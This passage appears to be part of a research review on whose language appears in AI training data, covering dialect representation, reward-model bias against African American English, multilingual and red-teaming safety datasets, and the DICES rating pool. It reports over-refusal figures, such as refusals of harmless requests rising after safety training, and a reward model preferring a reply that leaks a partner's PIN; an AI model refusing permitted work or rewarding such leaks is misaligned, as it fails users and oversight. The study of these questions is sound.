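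American English is therefore about as common in instruction data as on the web, and somewhat more common in preference and safety data. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the post-training total combines spelling with vocabulary and counts every occurrence. A few very common words can change that total substantially, so part of the difference between categories may reflect conversation topics.

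Some forms on the list are also poor evidence of nationality. Oxford University Press has long used -ize in British books, and Nayeem and Rafiei note that "catalogue" and "dialogue" are still used in formal American writing. These errors partly offset each other and are unlikely to explain a share of 76%.

The preference for American English also appears in the models. Nayeem and Rafiei tested base and post-trained versions of five model families on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used the American or British form. The British sentence was harder for every model to predict, even when both sentences had the same number of tokens, and the gap was wider after post-training in every family. This is consistent with alignment data adding to the skew, but the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

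When the researchers asked ten models to answer questions in English, an automatic classifier labelled 66% to 79% of each model's answers as American. Asking for British English reduced this share to between 30% and 70%. The share for StableLM-2, whose developer is British, fell only from 74% to 70% on encyclopedic questions. The classifier was about 93% accurate on American and British news passages.

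### The missing population

Nayeem and Rafiei describe American English as "overrepresented" in both pretraining and post-training data. They test the pretraining corpora for a significant difference from an even split, and they also treat any share above half in the post-training data as favouring American English. But an even split is the right baseline only for a population that writes the two sets of forms equally often, and the audit does not define such a population.

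Other baselines lead to different conclusions. About 340 million people live in the United States and 69 million in the United Kingdom, so a sample proportional to those two populations would be 83% American. By that baseline, the 21 datasets as a whole contain too little American English. However, schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand also follow largely British conventions. Including writers from those countries lowers the expected American share, which could fall below half if the population includes everyone who uses English as a second language. If the baseline is English on the web, instruction data is close to proportional and only the preference and safety data look skewed.

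A developer could also reject proportionality, as Biber did for corpora, and ask whether the dataset contains enough British English for a model to write it consistently when asked. The answers in British English suggest that some models were trained on too little of it, or have learned to ignore it. This complaint is more precise than saying that American English is overrepresented, because it specifies a purpose and a test.

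### African American English in the training data

African American English is a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, African Americans speak. Its features include habitual "be", as in "He be driving", and the omission of "is", as in "He at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 pretraining corpora for this variety, which they and some other researchers call African American Language. The classifier identified it in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, 0.18% in a later version of RedPajama with little filtering, and 0.0009% in a corpus restricted to educational material.

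Deas and colleagues call the variety underrepresented relative to US demographics. This comparison at least identifies a population, but the number of speakers does not determine how many documents they should have written. The true shares are probably lower, because three native speakers who read a sample of the flagged texts found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of rappers.

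Much of the text that looked like African American English was also unrepresentative of it. In the filtered version of C4, the readers judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the style to sell things. About 12% of the flagged documents shared long runs of words with hip hop lyrics, which differ from the language people use to ask for help with, for example, a tenancy agreement. Developers made the shortage worse by filtering the data, since 13 of 16 automatic filters were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream English.

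Alignment data has the same gap. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran detectors for African American English and Singlish grammar on the preference data for two open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The detectors flagged 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3.

Even these small numbers are too high, because the detectors produce false positives on what users type. Kou and colleagues also ran them on 162,842 opening messages from WildChat, and the detectors for African American English flagged 0.50%. A panel then checked 18 flagged messages and confirmed the dialect in three. Templates for creative writing, computer code and names caused most of the false positives. After correction, the estimate for African American English in WildChat was about 0.12%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.25%.

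The detectors also leave out some features, such as the missing -s in "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", for which the rule produced too many errors on standard text. The counts are therefore rough, but a developer who sampled prompts in their natural proportions would collect very few in either dialect.

### How reward models score the dialect

Ryan, Held and Yang reported in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) that preference tuning creates disparities between English dialects. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues looked for a cause in the reward model. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and used rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English. They then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

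The models picked the preferred reply less often in the translated version, by 4 percentage points on average and by as much as 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured the reply that gave the PIN away when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions of each reply. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, where 0 means no difference and 0.8 counts as large by convention. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. They did so even when the prompt was in African American English, with d between 0.34 and 0.85. A developer who trained a chatbot using these scores would reward it for switching to mainstream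 English.

The result changed on human-written text. For 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets with mainstream translations, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine significantly preferred African American English and two showed no significant preference. Values of d ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American English.

This could mean that the reward models were partly penalising awkward machine translation. In an earlier validation, speakers rated one set of the translation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written test was also unlike normal use, because the tweets weren't replies to a prompt and the researchers had to leave the prompt blank. All the evidence for lower accuracy and for steering towards mainstream English comes from translated text. It would be more convincing if speakers of the dialect had written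 the prompts and judged the replies.

### Two measures of accommodation

Kou and colleagues examined what finished chatbots do and which stage of training produced that behavior, neither of which can be learned from a reward model's scores. The study covered 10 lineages of open models, where a lineage is one model saved after successive stages of training. They wrote 287 requests and used rules to put each into six varieties of English, Standard American English, and informal and formal versions of the standard. They then measured accommodation, the tendency of speakers to adapt their language to the person they are talking to.

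Their first measure concerns the replies. The density D of a dialect in a text is the number of places where the text uses a dialect form, divided by the number of places where it could have. The convergence ratio for a variety v is

CR = [ D(replies to v) − D(replies to standard) ] / [ D(requests in v) − D(requests in standard) ],

with every D averaged over requests. Suppose that the dialect requests use a dialect form in 40% of the possible places and the standard ones never do. If the replies to the dialect requests use such forms in 4% of places and the other replies never do, the ratio is 0.04/0.40, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests did. Words copied from the request do not count. For features with too few possible places, such as British spelling, the researchers counted forms per 100 words instead.

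The matching bonus measures what a stage of training favours, even if the favoured text never appears in a reply. For a request x and a reply y of |y| tokens, let

r̂(x, y) = (1/|y|) [ log π_after(y|x) − log π_before(y|x) ],

where π_before and π_after are the probabilities that the model gives the reply before and after the stage. Apart from the constant β and the averaging over tokens, this is the reward that DPO assigns. Now take two replies with the same content, y_v in the user's variety and y_s in Standard English. The matching bonus is

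MB = [ r̂(x_v, y_v) − r̂(x_v, y_s) ] − [ r̂(x_s, y_v) − r̂(x_s, y_s) ].

The first bracket measures how far training moved the model towards the dialect reply when the user wrote in dialect (x_v). The second measures how far it moved when the user wrote the same request in Standard English (x_s). Subtracting the second from the first removes any general shift for or against dialect text. If the first bracket is −0.03 and the second is −0.01, the bonus is −0.02, which means training discouraged dialect replies more when the user wrote in dialect.

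### Formality survives training, informality does not

In most of the lineages, replies lost nearly all trace of an informal style. The table gives the convergence ratios for OLMo-2-7B, with every stage prompted in the same chat format.

| Feature of the request | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal register | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| British spelling | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
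| African American English | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The base model's figures depend heavily on the prompt. Its ratio for informal register was only 0.023 when Kou and colleagues presented the request as part of a transcript. The evidence for a change at the DPO stage is stronger because the prompt format stayed the same. DPO lowered convergence to informal register in all 10 lineages and to British spelling in nine.

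Formal requests were the exception, as replies kept adapting to them throughout, with a ratio of 0.141 for OLMo-2-7B after DPO. The model answers people who write formally somewhat more formally, but gives its standard answer to those who write casually.

The models could still produce African American English when asked. When the researchers told OLMo-2-7B to reply in the dialect, it used the features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, against about 1% by default. The researchers also queried five commercial chatbots in October 2026, and these too answered African American English in Standard English. But they answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, with ratios from 0.116 to 0.502, so post-training does not always remove a stigmatised variety.

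Register differences go beyond formality. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven instruction-tuned models with human writers on 67 grammatical and lexical features that Biber introduced in 1988. The models departed from human usage in all five registers tested: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. The study included no base models, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) pretrained small models on one register at a time and found that the choice of register made a large difference to their test scores. A model trained on the whole unfiltered mixture did better than any of the single-register models.

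### A preference that the replies conceal

When every user gets the same Standard English, an audit of replies cannot detect whether training treated dialects differently, but the matching bonus can. Kou and colleagues compared British and Australian spelling, which they class as prestige forms based on studies of attitudes, with African American English and Singlish, which they class as stigmatised. After they adjusted for the length of each reply and how likely it was beforehand, they found that DPO favoured matching the prestige forms in all 10 lineages. The average difference was 0.020 nats (units of natural log probability) per token. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that adds up to 2 nats, or a factor of about seven in the odds. A dialect reply can be so improbable to begin with that users would not notice a sevenfold change in its odds.

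Most of this preference came from discouraging the stigmatised varieties. The bonus for African American English was negative in nine lineages, while the bonus for British spelling was usually close to zero.

The preference data does not explain the bias in any simple way. For prompts in the OLMo-2-7B data that detectors flagged as African American English, the preferred and rejected replies contained equal amounts of the dialect in 87% of pairs, and the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. Judges seldom had a choice between a reply in dialect and one in Standard English, so they cannot have been consistently rejecting dialect replies. The model may have learned the bias from a general preference for polished prose, but Kou and colleagues did not test this.

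The finding should be treated with caution. The researchers added the adjusted comparison after registering their predictions, and without the adjustment the result reverses in one lineage. Their registered statistical model gave a positive effect in nine lineages, but the effect was clearly different from zero in only two. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so it cannot separate the effect of prestige from that of the kind of feature.

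Some of the registered predictions failed outright:

- Kou and colleagues expected the gap between prestige and stigmatised varieties in the replies to grow mainly at the DPO stage. It shrank during post-training in every lineage, because replies stopped adapting to nearly everyone.
- They expected dialect users to receive more formal replies than equally informal users of Standard English. After DPO, the replies to dialect users were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons.
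- They expected convergence to rise steadily as they added dialect pairs to the preference data. It did not rise at any of the amounts they had planned to test.

The base models already adapted more to British spelling than to African American English. Post-training kept that order but reduced how much the models adapted.

### How many dialect comparisons it takes

The last of those predictions is based on an experiment in which Kou and colleagues retrained a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on 120,000 of its original preference pairs plus some new ones. In each new pair, the prompt and the preferred reply were in the same dialect, either African American English or Singlish, and the rejected reply was the Standard English original of the preferred one. To test whether the model had learned more than a few set phrases, they measured convergence on dialect features left out of the new pairs.

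| New pairs | Share of all pairs | Gain in convergence over a control |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.000 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.043 |

A dose of 1,000 pairs, or 0.8%, had no visible effect either. The researchers added the largest dose after registering their plan, and its effect ranged from 0.023 to 0.090 across four training runs. If other models behave similarly, a dataset that includes dialect in proportion to its use, or even at 20 times that share, will leave the replies unchanged. This is a practical reason to size a stratum by what the model needs to learn.

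The largest dose of training pairs also had side effects. The model began using dialect features in replies to users of Standard English, at 0.10 to 1.06 per 100 words. Its Singlish replies contained 1.07 to 9.47 times as many of the trained features as the user's message, while its replies in African American English contained less than half as many. The model had learned from the pairs to favor dialect, but not when to use it or how much.

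Kou and colleagues then kept the dose at a third and changed the comparisons. For dialect users, the preferred reply had about as much dialect as the user's message, and the rejected reply was either standard or exaggerated. For users of Standard English, the preferred reply was standard. Convergence rose by 0.173, with no detectable increase in dialect for users of Standard English. The gain almost vanished when the researchers left out the pairs for those users, so the model apparently couldn't learn when to use the dialect without examples of when not to use it.

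The method still failed three of the researchers' five criteria. For example, its replies in African American English still used the dialect far less densely than the user did. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017.

### Whether a model should answer in the user's dialect

A chatbot that understands a dialect less well serves the dialect's speakers worse, and nobody in this literature defends that. Whether it should also write in the dialect is disputed.

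In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) argue that speakers should have the option of getting replies in their own variety of English. If a model understands every variety but writes only one, they argue, half of the problem remains and is harder to see. Mire and colleagues add that answering everyone in mainstream English treats African American English as deficient, and that some of its speakers already feel they must change how they write to get good results.

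The case against chatbots using African American English rests partly on what its speakers have told researchers. As Mire and colleagues report, Finch and colleagues (2025) found that speakers rated a chatbot using the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using Standard English. Sandoval and colleagues (2025), whom Kou and colleagues cite, found that Black American participants preferred mainstream English in formal settings and were more open to the dialect in informal ones. Chatbots also risk caricaturing the dialect, since Fleisig and colleagues (2024) found that asking a model to imitate a dialect increases stereotyping. A company that adopts the dialect to seem friendly may strike its speakers as mocking them or appropriating their speech.

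These findings are consistent with offering dialect as an option, since a person can reject it as a default and still want it available. They count against training a model to automatically mirror every user's dialect. They also make register relevant, because the same speaker may want a different style of reply about a court date than about a party.

More dialect data would help models understand dialect, but it would not settle what they should write. Much of the text that developers could easily add consists of lyrics, advertising and imitation. Even better text leaves open the question of what to reward, as Painter and colleagues found with Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They trained models on the International Corpus of English, in which linguists had sampled each variety by consistent criteria, and then compared several alignment methods. The method that most aggressively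 optimised a score for dialect features produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers, and people did not judge its output the most dialectal. Mire and colleagues also warn that racial biases from pretraining can persist even when a model's replies seem acceptable.

Preference comparisons could help establish what speakers of African American English want if those speakers made the comparisons, could choose between dialect and standard replies, and were told the situation. Even then, one preferred reply per prompt might not be enough, because speakers may disagree. The three native speakers who read texts for Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a native speaker had written them. They agreed much less on whether a text was appropriate for a model to produce (a kappa of only 0.19), and their agreement on whether it reinforced a stereotype was no better than chance.

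Letting each user choose which English a model uses would avoid imposing a majority's answer, but the models do not yet follow that choice reliably. Kou and colleagues trained a small model to accommodate dialect users, and it still used about 0.7 dialect features per 100 words after a user had asked for Standard English.

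## Aya and safety prompts in languages other than English

In early 2024, most public instruction datasets were entirely in English, and the multilingual ones were largely English material that had been translated or put into templates. Cohere's Aya project instead asked fluent speakers to write instructions in their own languages. Researchers at the company then had native speakers of eight languages write red-team prompts. Some newer safety datasets cover far more languages, but models wrote most of the text in them.

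### The Aya dataset

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long effort for which 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. It produced 204,114 prompt-reply pairs in 65 languages, with only about 2% of the pairs in English. Contributors wrote 68% of the pairs from scratch, 21% are edits of other contributors' work, and 11% are edits of older datasets, including machine translations.

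Aya drew its contributors from people who heard about the project and could sign in. Signing in at first required a Discord account, but the chat service is inaccessible or little used in some countries, so the researchers added Google accounts as an option. Among users who gave their details, 68.1% were men and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. OpenAssistant's volunteers were even more skewed toward men and young adults.

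Contributions to the Aya Dataset varied greatly by language. It has 14,597 items in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish, although both have tens of millions of speakers. Of all contributions, 58.8% were in Asian languages, 27.4% in African languages, and 13.8% in others. Singh and colleagues set no quotas, so these shares reflect who kept volunteering. They dropped any language with fewer than 50 items.

The median language in Aya had 15 annotators, but in 12 languages five or fewer people wrote all the items. One person wrote all the Zulu items and another wrote all the Sindhi. A model trained on the Zulu items therefore learns from a single person's use of the language and choice of what to ask.

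The project's rules also shaped what contributors wrote. Contributors earned points on a leaderboard, and halfway through the year the researchers added a quality score based on other contributors' ratings. The guidelines urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and replies became markedly longer. The dataset therefore reflects a preference for long answers, whether or not speakers of each language shared it.

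The Aya Collection, which Cohere released, has 513 million items in 114 languages. Nearly all of them are templated or machine-translated, and the 204,114 human-written items make up about 0.04%. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes the model trained on this material, reports 18.9 million training items built from contributors' templates. For these, a speaker wrote the instruction, such as a request to summarise an article, and the article came from an existing dataset.

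Developers have since replaced the models of that period, but the shortage that Aya addressed remains. In Cohere's follow-up, *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) still found a large gap in ability and safety between a few dominant languages and many others.

### The share of safety data in English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024.

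| Languages in the dataset | Datasets |
|---|---|
| English only | 113 (78.5%) |
| English and at least one other | 16 |
| Chinese only | 10 |
| Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean or Swedish only | 1 each |

One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. These figures count datasets, which range from 40 to 21.5 million prompts, so they do not show what share of the prompts is in English.

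Reusing older datasets helps keep the data English. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones. One later test set, for example, came entirely from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons.

Research papers on LLM safety also focus mostly on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications. Among those from 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered other languages. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

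More multilingual tests have appeared since then, but few concentrate on the languages with the least data. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examined 27 safety benchmarks, mostly multilingual or non-English. Seven focused on low-resource languages, a label that researchers often apply even to Bengali, which has 230 million native speakers. The review also included ten benchmarks for general abilities, nine of which focused on low-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu included those ten as examples of method, so they are not a fair sample of the field, but they show that researchers can collect native writing in these languages.

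The gap extends beyond text chatbots:

- **Text-to-image models:** Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, combined eight safety datasets with about 120,000 prompts. Only 1.6% were in languages other than English. Their automatic classifier found 636 prompts in Swahili but 85 in Spanish and two in Arabic, so it may have mistaken some garbled English for Swahili.
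- **Speech models:** Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, found that only 8% of 38 model releases documented any safety evaluation beyond English. In their own test of eight models, 5.1% of replies were unsafe in English and 10.0% in French, German, Italian and Spanish.

### Global and local harms

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built the Aya red-teaming dataset, described in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, by paying native speakers to write roughly 900 prompts in each of eight languages. The annotators worked from a list of harm categories, translated each prompt into English and labelled the harm as "global" or "local". A global harm is one that people everywhere recognise as harmful, while recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. The researchers' example of a local harm is a question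 in Filipino that assumes the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, should not go to school.

| Language | Prompts | Labelled local |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 25% |
| Arabic | 900 | 19% |
| All | 7,419 | 34% |

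The English figure shows that English speakers face local harms too. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because annotators had to judge whether people elsewhere would recognise a harm. The Arabic writers may have chosen different subjects from the Filipino writers, or they may have assumed that more of their concerns were universal.

To make training data, Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 of the human prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's model Command R+ write variations of them. Two Cohere models wrote replies, and OpenAI's GPT-4 picked the better reply. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six of the languages, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Safety examples made up about 15% of the data.

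The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful. The first row is calculated from the reductions the researchers report.

| Safety prompts used in training | Local test prompts | Global test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on either global or local harms helped with the other, and training on local harms alone worked best for both. Oddly, adding global prompts to local ones made the results worse. Aakanksha and colleagues think that models learn something common to both kinds of harm, but they call for more research into what distinguishes them.

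These figures depend on GPT-4's ability to recognise harm. Native speakers who rated a sample found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did. They considered 56.7% of the untrained model's replies harmful, against GPT-4's 30.8%. For the model trained on both kinds of harm, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Aakanksha and colleagues emphasise that the native speakers and GPT-4 often agreed, and both ranked the training methods in the same order. Some of the difference may be because the raters were asked to judge the prompt and reply together. The rest would be harm that GPT-4 missed, both when it measured the results and when it chose the replies to train on.

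The dataset is now used mainly as a test, and it is an easy one. In experiments from October 2026, four instruction-tuned open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 2.1% of the Aya prompts. On a newer multilingual test, the same models failed on 2.3% to 21.5%. Native speakers have also contributed to newer safety tests for single languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian.

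### Translating English prompts

Translation is a cheap way to cover more languages, and it lets researchers compare how a model treats the same request in each one. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used language models to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. On the translated sets, Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests too rarely outside English, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. If each language had its own prompts, researchers could not tell whether such differences came from the language or the prompts.

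A translated safety prompt must be as harmful as the original. Translation models also have their own safety training, and some refused to translate harmful-looking prompts in a pilot. In the two sets that needed repair, 978 of 6,820 translations (about 14%) failed the first checks, and repeated attempts reduced the failures to four. Dropping failed translations can bias a test, because refusals remove the prompts that a translation model treats as most dangerous.

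Further automatic checks found that 1.2% of the audited items were still in English. A separate model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as preserving the original meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues describe these checks as quality control, not proof of fidelity, which would require bilingual readers.

Even a perfect translation can miss a local harm. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) report a mild example from Ghana. A participant asked an image model for "An African man waving", and the model showed him waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon. An English dataset would label that prompt "harmless", and every translation would keep the label. A reviewer who did not know the custom would see nothing wrong with the picture. A chatbot would make the same kind of mistake in text if it told a visitor to hand over a gift with either hand.

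*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports an early experiment in training a model on translations of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful replies, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement.

### PLACES and prompts by local people

PLACES is a dataset of failures by text-to-image models, so its numbers do not apply to text chatbots. It is still a good test of local authorship because Rastogi and colleagues compared it with a general dataset collected through the same interface.

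The researchers worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, deliberately avoiding capitals and major cities. After workshops on AI safety, students wrote prompts over about 12 weeks, and local teaching staff checked their submissions. The comparison set, Adversarial Nibbler, came from an open online competition. An estimated 57% of its participants were in North America and 20% in Asia.

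| | PLACES | Adversarial Nibbler |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-image pairs | 26,139 | 3,025 |
| Known contributors | 524 | 104 |
| Languages found in prompts | 25 to 55 per region | 21 |
| Prompts with a culturally specific term | 58% | 74% |

Only 83 prompts appeared in both PLACES and Adversarial Nibbler. Adversarial Nibbler refers to particular cultures more often, but many of its references concern art, while those in PLACES are spread more widely over food, places, rituals, social relations and law. Counting cultural references would therefore have favoured the less varied dataset. One person also wrote a large share of the prompts found only in Adversarial Nibbler.

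For about 15% of the PLACES pairs, participants explained a harm or method in their own words because the form's options did not fit. Some objected to pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple. One participant in Karnataka asked for a picture of Indian children greeting their elders with respect and expected to see a child touching the elders' feet, but got a child shaking hands. Others reported bad omens, such as a broken mirror. Rastogi and colleagues call this mismatch between a safety policy's categories and a community's moral boundaries "normative dissonance".

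All the participants were university students, who are younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. The training materials were in English, and the researchers reviewed prompts every week and encouraged longer ones that drew on local life. The variety in PLACES is therefore partly due to the researchers' guidance. This is a reasonable way to fill a stratum, but the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

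### Templates in 60 languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) try to combine the broad language coverage of translation with local detail. To build their dataset, MSafeTemp, they expanded 200 English prompts from HarmBench into a test in 60 languages, and 2,500 from WildGuardMix into training and test data in 44.

In an invented, milder example of the method, an English prompt asks for a rude song about a football club. A model replaces the club's name with a slot marked "football club" and translates the rest. It then fills the slot with a generic term to make a translated version, a local rival's name to make a localised version, and something harmless to make a control, which tests whether a model refuses too much. The local names come from a "cultural card" that a model wrote for each language, listing relevant groups, organisations, events and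 institutions.

A second model first checks that each English template is valid and makes sense on its own. After translation, it checks the language, translation quality and slot positions. Once the slots are filled, a final check tests whether the prompt is coherent and still contains the intended harm.

The next table gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that six open models answered unsafely.

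| Model | English original | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Olmo's perfect score in English did not predict its failures in other languages. Llama was the safest model outside English. The English results come from only 200 prompts, so a difference as small as Gemma's could be chance.

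Localised prompts usually caused fewer failures than translated ones, but they also caused some that translated prompts did not. Neuwinger and colleagues compared identically worded requests in which one version used a generic term and the other named a real local group, institution or event. Of the requests that made a model fail in at least one version, only 40% to 45% did so in both. In roughly a quarter, the model refused the generic version but complied with the local one.

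Local culture may not explain all of these. The study also found that many templates make a model fail with some fillings but not others, so two sets of generic names would probably also produce different results. The size of that difference is the baseline for judging how much the local names add.

Training on MSafeTemp made models safer, including in languages absent from the training data. For Olmo-3-7B, unsafe replies to HarmBench prompts fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Apertus-8B improved on both measures.

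People checked only a small part of the data. Safety experts covered 11 of the languages, with one or two experts per language, and made 600 judgements in total. They rated the prompts about 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and about 4.5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so some refusals counted as excessive may have been justified.

### Whose definition of harm survives

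Each method gives different people control over which situations enter the dataset and which of them count as harmful.

| Method | Who chose the situations | Who decided what was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (Al Sahili and colleagues) | builders of the English datasets | the same builders |
| Local authors (Aya red-teaming) | native speakers, within a given list of categories | the speakers for prompts, GPT-4 for replies |
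| Local authors (PLACES) | students at four universities | the students, with local staff checking |
| Templates (Neuwinger and colleagues) | builders of the English datasets, with local names from a model | the same builders, with a model checking |

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that builders construct harm through their choice of prompts, categories and measures, rather than discovering it. HarmBench, for instance, defines harm by a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A template made from one of its prompts can name an extremist group that only Indonesians know, but it cannot add a kind of harm missing from the English collection, such as a breach of temple etiquette. Neuwinger and colleagues also note that every variant keeps the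 label of its English original, even if the local name makes the request much worse.

Local authors can describe local harms in a dataset, but a later stage of training may discard that information. In the Aya experiment, native speakers provided information about their communities, and GPT-4 then chose which replies to reward. If GPT-4 did not identify what made a reply about the Badjao offensive, the speaker's knowledge was not passed on to the model being trained.

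Another difficulty with giving local people the final say is that they may disagree with one another. One PLACES participant flagged a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Some residents might find the scene offensive and others friendly. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do in such cases. A single submission is evidence that someone objects, but estimating how many others would agree requires showing the same picture to many people and recording who they are.

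## DICES: safety ratings from a balanced pool

DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, but Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) collected at least 60 for each of 1,340 conversations. They recruited annotators to balance groups such as men and women, and released every individual rating.

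### Two sets of conversations

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators recruited | 173 | 123 |
| Removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Countries | India (93), United States (80) | United States |
| Main groups balanced | country, gender | ethnicity, age, gender |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 (104 after removals) |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

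The conversations, each at most five turns long, came from a collection of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. Annotators saw the whole conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply. Some replies were mild. *SimBench* (2025) reprints an example in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

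The DICES-350 form began with a question about whether the conversation made sense. It then had eight questions on harmful content, four on unfair bias, one on misinformation, one on political affiliation and two on company policy, such as whether the chatbot promoted a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any of these later questions, their overall rating of the conversation was "unsafe". If they answered "unsure" to at least one and "yes" to none, it was "unsure". Just over 60% of the overall ratings in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

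This rule is sensitive to mistakes. If an annotator has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, a harmless reply has a 28% chance of being rated "unsafe" with 16 questions and a 38% chance with 24. Differences in how readily people tick boxes can therefore look like differences in values. The form also gives annotators different roles. The policy questions ask them to apply Google's standard, which Coyne calls extension, while the bias questions are closer to asking for evidence of what people find offensive.

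For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues planned for equal numbers of annotators in 12 combinations of three age groups and four ethnicities. After they removed some annotators, the pool had 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. The ethnic groups were close to equal, but the combinations were not, with 12 Asian millennials and only two white ones. The researchers flagged people for removal partly for disagreeing with others unusually often, an awkward criterion for a dataset about disagreement, although they inspected each person's answers before removing anyone.

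### What a majority label hides

Suppose 100 people rate a reply, 20 from group A and 80 from group B. Sixteen people in group A and 20 in group B rate it unsafe. That makes 36 out of 100, so the majority label is "safe", although 80% of group A rated it unsafe.

A single rating of this reply would be "safe" 64% of the time and could not show the split. Three annotators drawn at random would include nobody from group A about half of the time. The total of 36 objections does not show the split either, because it would be the same if 36% of each group had objected. Detecting the split requires many ratings of the same reply and a record of who gave them.

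With both, one can divide the disagreement into two parts. Let p be the share of all annotators who object, p_g the share in group g, and w_g that group's share of the pool. Then

p(1 − p) = Σ w_g p_g(1 − p_g) + Σ w_g (p_g − p)².

The left side is the total variance of the ratings. The first sum measures disagreement within groups, and the second measures disagreement between them. In the example, 0.230 = 0.182 + 0.048. Differences between the groups account for only 21% of the variance, even though the two groups, taken separately, would give the reply opposite labels.

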